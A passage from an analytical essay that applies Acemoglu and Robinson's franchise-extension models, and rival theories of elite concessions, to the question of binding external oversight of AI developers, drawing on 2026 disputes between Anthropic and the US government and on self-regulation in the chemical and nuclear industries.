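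The example also assumes that the masses look only at present conditions and never punish the elite for a broken promise. Acemoglu and Robinson drop this assumption in an appendix. The elite can then promise smaller payments in quiet periods too, because if it stops paying, the masses will accept nothing but the vote at the next threat. At *q* = 0.2, the elite would have to pay 6 under threat and about 1.8 in quiet periods, which would cost it less than cheating and losing power later. It would rather cheat only if *q* were below about 0.09. Promises still fail when threats are rare enough, but in this example memory makes them believable over most of the range where they had failed.

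The elite has to extend the vote at the first threat only when threats are very rare, with *q* below about 0.07. Suppose again that *q* = 0.2, and that the masses expect to get the vote at the next threat. Taking 6 now and waiting is then worth about 14.5 a period to them, more than they would get by revolting, so the elite is tempted to pay and delay. But if it delays every time, the masses again get only occasional payments, worth 11.68, and they revolt. As in Egorov and Harstad's standoff between a firm and a regulator, neither side can settle on a fixed plan. *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2018) corrects the 2000 paper's main proposition, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), in the Journal of Politics, comments on the correction.

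The 2000 model assumes that the vote is irreversible, but France adopted universal male suffrage in 1849 and took the vote away from 2.8 million men the following year. Louis Napoleon's coup followed in 1851. The theory does not require a perfect commitment, though. In the example, if losing the vote would return the masses to 10 for ever, they should still accept the vote as long as the chance of losing it is no more than about one in nine per period.

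Elites can also use force. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites democratise when repression is costly enough and their promises are not credible. An elite that rarely faces a threat needs few crackdowns, so it can accept a higher cost for each one. At *q* = 0.2, the elite in the example would rather repress than extend the vote if each crackdown cost it less than about 21. At *q* = 0.6, where transfers are available and cheaper than extending the vote, it would repress only if each crackdown cost less than about 5. A rare threat could therefore lead to either repression or democracy, depending on the cost of a crackdown.

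Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) admit to using Occam's razor "rather brutally and heroically". Their boldest simplification is perhaps to treat the whole elite as one player, and the main rival theories start without that assumption.

### Elites divided among themselves

Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, argue that most members of an elite can want a wider franchise even when nobody threatens the elite, because politicians who have few voters to please will win them over with individual favors.

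Suppose a town has 100 voters and a budget of 100. One politician offers to split the whole budget among 51 voters, who would get almost 2 each. A rival proposes waterworks worth 1.5 to every resident. The first politician wins, even though the handouts average only 1 per voter and voters don't know beforehand who will receive them. If the town gives 1,000 people the vote, splitting the budget among a bare majority yields only about 0.2 each, while the waterworks are still worth 1.5 to everyone. The second politician now wins, and the original voters can expect to be better off.

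Lizzeri and Persico think their theory fits the growth of public spending in nineteenth-century Britain. *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* groups it with accounts in which extending the vote leads more people to contribute to public goods. In these accounts, an elite shares power when it can't pay for a valuable project alone, much as a company's owners might bring in new shareholders.

Acemoglu and Robinson consider a different kind of division, competition between parties. In 1866 Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives helped to defeat a Liberal reform bill, and in 1867 they passed a more radical one. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that both parties thought reform was inevitable and were fighting over its terms. They doubt that the Conservatives were bidding for new voters, because the Act raised the electorate by 145 per cent in the boroughs and only 45 per cent in the counties, where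 the party was strong, and it lost the next election. They concede that losing an election doesn't prove that a party wasn't trying to win it, but the smaller increase in the counties is stronger evidence.

They also doubt that the elite simply came to believe in democracy. Rousseau and Paine were widely read early in the century, so ideas alone can't easily explain why reform came so much later in Sweden than in Britain. They make an exception for votes for women, which did little to redistribute income between rich and poor and which they attribute mostly to changing values.

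### Lenders and the newly rich

Rulers may also give up power because they need money. North and Weingast (1989) studied seventeenth-century England, where the Crown wanted to borrow but could refuse to repay. Suppose lenders want 5 per cent on a safe loan and think there is a 20 per cent chance that a king will default and pay nothing. They need to charge him about 31 per cent to break even. If a parliament that includes people like them controls his finances, and the chance of default falls to 2 per cent, they can charge about 7 per cent, so the king benefits from giving up control.

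Like Acemoglu and Robinson, North and Weingast describe a ruler whose promises are worthless while nobody can enforce them. North and Weingast's theory does not involve a revolution by the poor, however. The people who gain influence are already rich, and they get it because the ruler wants to borrow from them. The theory seems to explain early parliaments much better than it explains votes for labourers, who had little to lend.

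Ansell and Samuels (2014) look at people who are getting rich but have no political power, such as merchants and industrialists under a landed aristocracy. As their wealth grows, the government has more to seize, so they push for democracy to limit what it can take. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, by contrast, the poor want democracy so that they can tax the rich.

The two theories therefore differ on inequality. If it grows because a new business class is getting richer, Ansell and Samuels expect more pressure for democracy from people who do not want redistribution. Acemoglu and Robinson point to the rise in British taxes after the 1867 Reform Act extended the vote. Taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to about 19 per cent in 1927, and the tax system became more progressive. The First World War fell within this period, so the wider franchise can't explain the whole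 change. Some opponents of the Act had predicted this outcome. Lord Elcho, a Liberal who resisted reform, warned that democracy meant "enabling the poor to tax the rich".

Modernisation theory, in which democracy follows economic growth, is older than any of these models. *Democracy, Democratization, Institutions, and Inequality* (2025) contrasts this steady progression with Acemoglu and Robinson's emphasis on institutions and on how elites respond to inequality.

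### Did revolutions frighten elites into reform?

As part of their evidence, Acemoglu and Robinson quote Earl Grey, the prime minister behind the 1832 Act, as saying that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Osborne (2017), an economist at the University of Toronto, found that the quotation joins remarks from two occasions, and that the part about revolution dates from November 1830, before there was any bill. He also argues that by "revolution" Grey meant a drastic change to the electoral system, including universal suffrage, rather than an uprising. That reading is convincing in context, so the best quotation no longer supports their argument, but the riots that had broken out repeatedly since 1811 still do.

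A statistical test needs a measure of how threatened elites felt, which nobody recorded. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) used revolutions in other countries as a proxy, on the theory that an uprising in Paris would alarm the king of Denmark and encourage his subjects. They listed 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 in which armed rivals with popular support controlled parts of the state for at least a month, and based their main results on the 16 largest. In some versions of the test, they gave more weight to revolutions in countries that were closer in distance or language.

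They then tested the idea in two ways. The first test tracked the share of voting-age adults who could vote in 12 Western European countries, counting only men until women got the vote. One more revolution elsewhere in Europe was associated with an increase in that share of almost two percentage points in the short run, and around 30 in the long run because gains in the franchise tended to persist. The second looked at the timing of major reforms and found that one more revolution raised the odds of a reform that year by 75 per cent. For a country with a 3 per cent chance of reform in a normal year, the chance would rise to about 5 per cent.

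Something else, such as a fashion for liberal ideas or a bad harvest, could have caused both the revolutions and the reforms. The order of events in 1848 is some evidence against this. Revolution broke out in Paris on 22 February, and rulers announced concessions in Denmark on 18 March, in the Netherlands on 27 March and in Belgium on 29 March. Aidt and Jensen also found that nearby revolutions had larger effects than distant ones, which a continent-wide spread of liberal ideas would not obviously produce. The result held when they took into account the number of liberal writers in each country. By their estimate, unmeasured differences between countries would have to matter 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole effect.

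Income, education and urbanisation mostly had no clear effect, which counts against modernisation theory, though Aidt and Jensen did not design the study to test it. Being at war had a clearer effect, adding roughly three to four percentage points to the share of people with the vote in the first set of tests. The evidence on inequality gives mixed support to Acemoglu and Robinson's theory. Revolutions abroad did less to extend the vote in more unequal countries, which Aidt and Jensen take as a sign that elites there had more to fear from democracy.

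These results are good evidence that fear of revolution led to reform, but much weaker evidence about promises. Aidt and Jensen left payments out of their version of the model, so their main test can't show that elites extended the vote because payments would have failed. Adding welfare spending as a control had little effect on the result. They also acknowledge that foreign revolutions may have worked indirectly, by giving reformers within the elite an argument against their colleagues. That would bring their explanation closer to theories of divided elites.

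Studies of other samples have also linked the threat of revolution to democratisation. Przeworski's *Conquered or Granted?* (2009) used worldwide data from the beginning of representative institutions and found that governments extended the vote to poorer classes in response to revolutionary threats, while votes for women had more to do with parties competing for support. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* describes similar evidence from sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007.

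The most direct test of the claim about rare and constant threats comes from Imperial Russia. In *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies*, Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2017) compared districts after the government created new local self-government bodies in the 1860s, to see whether peasants had won more seats where they had rebelled more often in the previous decade. Because records of unrest are patchy, they also used two factors that influenced it, the history of serfdom and religious divisions, to isolate the effect of unrest.

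Peasants got less representation where unrest had been more frequent, as the model predicts and most other theories don't. But the pattern of redistribution in later years did not fit the model's explanation, which is that seats served as a commitment to future transfers. A government that distrusted its most rebellious peasants might also have given them fewer seats, even if it was not trying to make its promises believable.

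## How a firm's concession differs from a bargain between elites and masses

A developer can withdraw a published safety policy once the pressure has gone, just as an elite can withdraw a promise of money to the poor. But nineteenth-century elites had no authority above them, whereas a developer works under a government that can fine it, inspect it or take its product off the market. A developer's promises might therefore be made believable without a transfer of power. Whether the comparison holds depends largely on how far the public can count on that government.

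### Two bargains, point by point

The public threatens a developer with votes, lawsuits, cancelled subscriptions and resignations, which do less damage than the violent revolt the poor threatened against the elite but recur more often. Americans elect the House of Representatives every two years, so the threat from voters recurs regularly, although they may care more about something else by the next election. In the franchise model, a recurring threat makes promises easier to believe.

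Staff can probably hurt a developer faster than voters can. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by the blogger jhallard, who spent some years doing technical work at a frontier laboratory, argues that a handful of researchers can decide whether a company leads or trails. They move easily between companies because non-compete agreements do not bind them in California, and many are rich enough to leave on principle. They are also a small and unusual group, so they may want different things from a developer than the public does.

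The biggest difference is that a court can order a company to honour a contract, whereas nobody could make an elite keep its word in a quiet period. The franchise model can show how much this matters if we add a court that, with probability *e*, makes the elite pay the transfer *T* in a quiet period too. In the earlier notation, the masses then accept payments instead of the vote if *y* + *T*(1 − β(1 − *q*)(1 − *e*)) is at least *R*.

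With the earlier numbers (*y* = 10, *T* = 6, *R* = 13, β = 0.9) and a threat in one period out of five, payments failed to prevent a revolt. With a court, they succeed once *e* reaches about 0.31. Even if the masses could never threaten the elite again, a court that enforced the promise 45 per cent of the time would be enough. So a rather unreliable court can replace the vote that the model needed to prevent a revolt. But a court can enforce only legal obligations, and a voluntary policy that a company may openly rewrite creates very few.

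A developer's outside option, meaning what it can do if it refuses, also differs from an elite's. It can move some work abroad, though data centres are hard to move. It also has more to fear from rivals, who may overtake it while it complies. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that each company can slow its own work but not that of the others. By contrast, Britain's landowners did not lose their position to French landowners when they extended the vote.

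The elite gave up rule over people, including the power to set everyone's taxes. A developer that accepts an auditor gives up some control over a product but keeps its property and most of its profits, so the public should find this concession easier to win. The developer's control is most like rule when its model could cause a catastrophe, because the people at risk would include many who never used the model or agreed to anything.

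Acemoglu and Robinson treat the elite as a single class whose members give up their own power. In a company, managers make the decisions and answer to owners. A chief executive who accepts oversight gives up something that belongs largely to shareholders, so he may be more willing to accept it than they would be. He also commits only his own company.

Taking away the vote usually meant confronting the people who had it, although France managed it in 1850. A developer can drop a policy by itself. It cannot repeal a statute alone, but a statute requiring audits is less protected than the right to vote, because auditors have no power to defend it comparable to the votes that voters can use to defend their right.

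### Hall's case for treating a company as a ruler

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, makes the best case for the analogy in *The Enlightened Absolutists* (Free Systems, 2026). He has helped Meta design outside oversight of its content moderation and discloses that Meta still pays him as an adviser. His essay appeared in January, a week after Anthropic published a revised "constitution" describing how its model Claude should behave.

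Hall admires the document but denies that it is a constitution, because Anthropic writes it, interprets it, enforces it and can rewrite it at will. The document instructs Claude to resist illegitimate concentrations of power, including by Anthropic. But Hall points out that Anthropic also trains Claude, and could train it to approve of whatever the company does. He compares Anthropic to Frederick the Great, the Prussian king who favoured religious tolerance and a free press, but whose successors had no obligation to agree with him. Hall asks what would happen to Anthropic's values after a stock-market listing, a takeover or a change of leadership.

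Hall takes from North and Weingast the idea that a constraint has to be self-enforcing. After the revolution of 1688, the English Parliament had to approve changes to taxes and loans, it agreed to fund the state, and it could credibly threaten to remove the monarch. The people who might have broken the bargain therefore had reason to keep it. Hall adds that England went on to outcompete its rivals, and he thinks a developer under real constraints might do the same by attracting better researchers and earning more trust.

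As a modest first step, he proposes that Anthropic set up an external board of five to seven members whose only task is to prevent a dictatorship by a company, a government or an AI system. A contract would guarantee the board access to safety evaluations, deployment decisions and internal deliberations. The board could delay any deployment by 90 days for an independent review, after a board vote or a formal petition from employees. He says he probably puts catastrophic risk lower than most of the people who wrote Claude's constitution do, but he takes their fears at face value and asks what they should then be willing to accept.

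Hall also thinks the board has to exist before the capability it would control does. Lawsuits, regulators and competitors restrain a drug company, but a developer with a decisive lead in AI might be able to escape all three.

Hall addresses the worry that a company that restrains itself will lose to those that don't. He argues that a well-designed constitution need not slow a company down and could even speed it up, by reassuring researchers who fear they are helping someone seize power. He also expects the first company to accept outside control to set a standard that others would look bad refusing. If that isn't enough, he suggests, a company could offer to accept outside review, with a power to halt its work, once OpenAI and Google DeepMind accept the same. He likens this to arms control.

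The first of these replies seems too optimistic. jhallard estimates that a given model falls behind the best commercial ones within about a quarter, which is as long as the board's delay would last. Suppose a new model would earn 100 a month for the four months before rivals match it. A 90-day delay would then cost the developer 300 of that 400. If the board delayed one release in ten, the average cost would be 30 per release, or 7.5 per cent of the lead's value, and better recruitment might cover that. If it delayed half of them, the average cost would be 37.5 per cent, and no plausible gain in reputation would make up for it. A single company could therefore afford Hall's board mainly if the board rarely delayed a release.

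The conditional offer is the most promising of the three because the company gives up almost nothing until rivals accept. That also means a company can make the offer insincerely if it is sure its rivals will refuse. Someone would also have to check that each rival's board has the power to stop a release.

### Courts, contracts and the missing party

Hall's board would rely on the state for enforcement, so it would not be self-enforcing in the sense that North and Weingast meant. If Anthropic ignored the board, board members could warn the public and go to court, and the state would enforce a court order. Lenders to the English Crown had no such outside enforcer, but Parliament could cut off the king's money or replace him.

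A developer has always been able to bind itself by signing a contract with a heavy penalty, writing a restriction into its charter, or asking a legislature for a law. Rosenbacke and colleagues set out a similar sequence. A laboratory first publishes who holds which powers, which it can do alone. It then signs a contract that lets an outsider stop its work, and finally a law makes the arrangement last. Having these options weakens Hall's comparison of developers with absolute monarchs, but it arguably strengthens his complaint, because a developer that leaves its promises in a voluntary policy has chosen to do so, whereas a king could truthfully say that no court had the power to bind him.

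The English comparison also fits poorly because the lenders were protecting themselves. Their loans gave them leverage over the king, and the settlement secured those loans. A developer's investors have similar leverage, but they want a return and may see a 90-day delay as a threat to it. Researchers who would resign over safety are a better match. The public has not lent the developer money and has no agreement with it.

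Under ordinary contract law, only the parties and anyone the contract was meant to benefit directly can sue over a breach, and the parties can usually change the contract by agreement. Hall insists that Anthropic must not be able to dismiss the enforcer or rewrite the contract alone. Even then, the company and a sympathetic board could weaken the terms together. The vote did not have this weakness, because the people it was meant to protect held it themselves.

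A statute closes some of the gap by letting officials sue on the public's behalf, as the Illinois attorney general can. The public then needs those officials to share roughly its goals.

### A government with aims of its own

In 2026 the US government used its power over a frontier developer more forcefully than any government had before. It first did so because Anthropic refused to remove a safeguard.

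The government and Anthropic agreed on most of the facts in court. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic in July 2025 worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them or seeing how the Pentagon was using the model.

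That autumn the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that the model was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree, or he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress had created for suppliers whom an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat Anthropic as essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

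Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the case for the designation, emailed Anthropic's chief executive about a draft contract and said "we are very close here". By April the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly deploying Mythos, Anthropic's newest model.

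In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She found that the designation broke the statute Hegseth had relied on and that the government had denied Anthropic a fair process. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, so its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

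The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and the Pentagon won that case. In April, judges in Washington refused to suspend the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supply during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the law concerned "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government no longer claimed Anthropic could alter a model already in military use.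 The court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant it, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, though the ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government.

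Hegseth made a serious argument that elected leaders, not "unelected tech executives," should control the armed forces, which closely resembles the case for binding oversight of AI companies. But he could have acted on it by buying from another company. Instead, he tried to cut off Anthropic's business with every military contractor, punishing the company for the restriction where other developers could see it. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former officials asked the court in Washington to reconsider its ruling, arguing that no company can keep a safety commitment if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation.

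The second confrontation was over what Anthropic could sell to everyone else. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, it received an order forbidding it to give any foreign national access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties and given no reason for the order. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers that evening.

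Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the cause to be a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, which had exposed only minor software flaws that other companies' models could also find. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (2026) reports that CNN learned Amazon had reported the method. The government lifted the order on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reports that Anthropic had by then pledged to address security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June at the White House's request.

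The June order met two parts of the definition of binding external oversight, because Anthropic did not control the body that issued it and could not refuse the consequences. But there was no published safety standard, so neither Anthropic nor its competitors could tell what they had to do to comply. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair statutory process grounded in technical facts. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants AI regulation, said much the same. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* quotes him warning against "impulse and political favoritism" in such decisions.

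The state does have power over the firm, and in June that power was very strong, but the state is made up of several bodies with different aims. In the same spring, some officials were banning Anthropic's products while others were adopting them, and two courts disagreed about whether parallel designations were lawful. A developer that accepts binding oversight has to consider who will run it after the next election, so even a well-meaning company has a reason to prefer private arrangements. The same uncertainty gives the public a reason to want oversight that has some independence from the White House.

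### If developers outgrow their regulators

If Hall is right that constraints must come before the capability, a company differs much less from a ruling elite. A developer might become hard to regulate because the government depends on its models, officials cannot understand them, or the company uses them to win lawsuits and elections. The court in the franchise example would then enforce promises less and less often, and the public might never get another chance to apply pressure.

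If the state's power to punish a developer fades over time, the developer gains from delay. For example, an annual audit might cost the developer 12, while the state could impose a penalty of 30 for dropping it. If that penalty shrinks by 30 per cent each year, it is worth 30, then 21, 14.7 and 10.3, so the developer keeps its promise for three years and breaks it in the fourth. It therefore has a strong incentive to spend those years negotiating. The people applying pressure should ask for an institution at once, just as the masses in the franchise model should demand the vote while they can still revolt.

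However, an early institution does not help if its orders depend on the same fading punishment, because companies will still ignore it in the fourth year. It has to slow the decline. If the punishment lost only 10 per cent a year, the audits would last nine years instead of three. The institution could achieve this by training inspectors who understand the models, for example, or by giving them access before release. The vote did something similar by changing who controlled the state, but a law that only requires a yearly audit might not slow the decline.

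The argument also assumes that growing capabilities strengthen developers more than governments, which is far from certain because government agencies use the same models. It assumes that one developer pulls far enough ahead to escape its competitors, but jhallard describes the leading laboratories as swapping places within weeks. It assumes that a company can put itself beyond the reach of officials who control its chips, electricity and buildings, but jhallard thinks a determined government could hand an existing data centre to a rival within weeks, if the rival could run it.

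Governments find it difficult to make a developer build something. jhallard imagines the Pentagon forcing Anthropic to retrain a model without its refusals. The work takes twice as long as usual, senior researchers resign, investors lose confidence, and the government ends up in control of a company that is no longer at the frontier. The events of 2026 fit the general point of this scenario. February's ultimatum did not make Anthropic drop its two restrictions, while June's order took two models off the market within hours. Safety oversight mostly requires the power to stop a release, and developers are not yet hard to stop.

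Acting early also has risks. Officials who write rules before they understand the technology may require the wrong tests, and the next government would inherit any strong institution they create. Hall counts a government armed with AI among the three dictatorships he fears. The case for acting early is therefore stronger for institutions with narrow powers, published standards and a right of appeal than for those with broad authority to intervene.

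### Predictions that separate the two accounts

AI developers' concessions should follow the franchise model if developers are like ruling elites, and models of regulation if they are firms under a working state. In models of regulation, a company weighs the cost of each response against the chance of a strict law.

| What to observe | Developers as a ruling elite | Developers as firms under a state |
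|---|---|---|
| A severe scare that people expect to fade | Outsiders gain lasting powers, such as a right to stop releases | Companies offer pledges, which weaken as the scare passes |
| Steady pressure, year after year | Companies offer benefits they can withdraw | Companies accept laws and enforceable contracts |
| Several companies facing the same pressure | Similar concessions, because they share an interest | Different concessions, depending on owners, managers and market position |
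| Rules for one company or for all | Little preference between them | Much greater willingness when rivals must comply too |
| Countries that use the models but cannot regulate the developers | The same demands as in the developers' home country | Stronger demands for direct control, because no local court can enforce a promise |
| Government orders as models improve | Slower compliance and lighter penalties | Prompt compliance, whatever the models can do |

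The first two rows are the most useful because the two accounts predict opposite things. In the franchise model, elites extend the vote when the threat is rare and offer only payments when it is constant. In the models of regulation, a brief scare hardly changes the chance of a law, so the company needs to give only a few assurances. If the threat persists, the company prefers a law it can accept. It is hard to measure what people expected at the time, since a scare that looks brief in hindsight may have seemed permanent to the managers who responded to it.

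Differences between companies are easier to see but are weaker evidence, because real elites also disagreed about reform. Identical pledges from six companies are ambiguous too, because companies copy one another and a government may have written the text.

A developer that took up Hall's conditional offer would provide a clearer test. Suppose its rivals accepted equivalent boards. If the developer then gave its own board the power to delay a release, competition had probably been the obstacle. If it raised new objections instead, its managers had presumably wanted to keep control for its own sake, as an elite would.

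The last row has one good observation so far. Anthropic obeyed the June order the same day, although it thought the order was wrong. It had filed for a stock-market listing only weeks earlier, so it had more reason than usual to avoid a fight. It would be a sign that the balance was changing if a developer moved a banned model abroad or kept it running during a court challenge, or if a government waived a penalty because its own agencies needed the model.

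## What happened in other industries

Anthropic's prompt obedience in June 2026 is one case from a young industry. Chemical makers, nuclear utilities, Indian factories, Boeing and Meta have longer records under outside or collective oversight, and economists have measured some of the results. The quality of the evidence varies. The Indian evidence comes from a randomised experiment, and chemical makers that joined a scheme can be compared with similar firms outside it. The evidence on nuclear utilities, Boeing and Meta consists of histories without a comparison group.

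### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The reputations of other chemical companies suffered too. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent over the 1980s, and that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, made its members adopt a code called Responsible Care, which the Canadian industry had launched four years earlier.

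The association had begun in 1872 as a defence against harmful regulation, so forestalling regulation was probably part of the purpose. Nash found that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that citizens or officials consider untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which tempts each firm to leave the effort to others.

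Responsible Care listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Members promised to keep reducing waste but chose by how much, so a company could in principle have complied with a trivial reduction. Each chief executive signed an annual self-assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel persistent offenders but had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

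To see whether the code worked, King and Lenox used the emissions reports that federal law requires from American factories. They followed 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals, based on the size of spill that triggers an emergency response. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, because those are the trigger amounts for the two chemicals. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

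The firms that joined tended to be large and well known, and they polluted more than their size and products would predict. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so the safer conclusion is that members improved no faster. The industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Only non-members began improving faster after 1990, perhaps because campaigners turned their attention to firms outside the scheme.

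Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. A later paper, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), covered 3,278 plants up to 2001. To account for which firms chose to join, it predicted participation partly from whether a firm had belonged to the association before the code existed. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the scheme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so this was an increase equal to nearly four years of that decline.

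Accidents may be an exception. Between 1988 and 2001, member plants seem to have had between 0.7 and 3 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants than comparable plants, depending on the statistical method. An explosion costs the plant's owner a great deal, whereas neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution, so a code that spreads good practice could plausibly reduce accidents without reducing pollution.

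In response to the criticism, the industry said that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002). King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report credited his study with a direct role in the reform. From 2005 every member needed independent certification. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* compared accidents at 1,460 facilities from 1995 to 2010 and found no statistically significant effect. Accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest benefit, but outside certification clearly did not transform the programme.

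The Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution* suggests a likely reason for the disappointing record: most firms may comply voluntarily only if someone enforces the code against the few who would otherwise free-ride. Responsible Care's members had little reason to expect such enforcement.

### Nuclear power: peer pressure with a regulator behind it

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to stricter federal rules, and by December the utilities had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the best-known history of INPO, takes its title from the companies' dependence on one another. One badly run plant could turn the public against all of them, and no utility could put its reactors to another use.

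The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. According to the commission, a team of about 20 people inspects each site every two years. Roughly a third are permanent staff, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest are borrowed from other companies for that one inspection. They spend two weeks on the site and several more on analysis, then grade it from 1 (best) to 5. At a conference each year, the institute's president reads every site's grade to the chief executives in a closed room, and an executive whose plant receives a 4 has to explain it on the spot. A 5 means a shutdown, and at the time of the study no site had received one since the late 1980s.

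The grades also affect insurance premiums, because the utilities' mutual insurer can read them and charges less to plants with better grades. A company that left the institute would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably lose its cover. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) says that the institute had never needed to suspend a member.

The institute established its authority at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where its inspectors began reporting serious problems in December 1984, including workers asleep on the job. The owner's response to further inspections, meetings and letters did not satisfy them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, then ordered the plant to shut down, and an industry panel condemned the owner's plan for reopening it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988, partly because of peer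 pressure, but only after the regulator had stopped the plant from earning money.

King and Lenox cite Rees's description of the regulator as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and consider this role the main difference from Responsible Care. The institute keeps its grades from the public but notifies the regulator of serious problems at particular plants. A utility that ignores its peers can therefore expect a visit from the regulator, which has the power to close its plants.

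Safety at American nuclear plants improved a great deal. According to INPO, the typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63 per cent of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91 per cent, most had no such shutdowns, and radiation doses and staff accident rates had fallen by a factor of seven. These are the institute's own figures. Every operator had joined, so there were no non-members to compare them with, and federal rules changed over the same years. The institute probably deserves a good share of the credit, but the size of its contribution is unknown.

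Safe operation was also profitable for nuclear utilities. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes an estimate by an executive at the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. A utility that followed the institute's advice sold more electricity, whereas chemical firms could not expect to sell more by cutting their emissions.

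Several start-ups building new kinds of reactor are reluctant to join the institute. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme was among its supplier participants. An adviser to one start-up said it was too early to commit without knowing how the regulator would oversee small commercial reactors. The regulator's chairman has justified plans for fewer inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. But the institute may work partly because of the regulator's oversight, so reducing that oversight could make it less effective.

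Other voluntary schemes have failed when officials relied on them alone. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill gives the example of coal ash, the toxic residue from power stations. Electric utilities that had opposed regulation adopted a voluntary plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency held off on regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash and water.

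### Gujarat: changing who hires the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly pollution audits of its dirtier factories since 1996, when its High Court ordered them because government inspections had failed. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. On paper, the safeguards were respectable. An auditor could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row and could be struck off for filing false reports.

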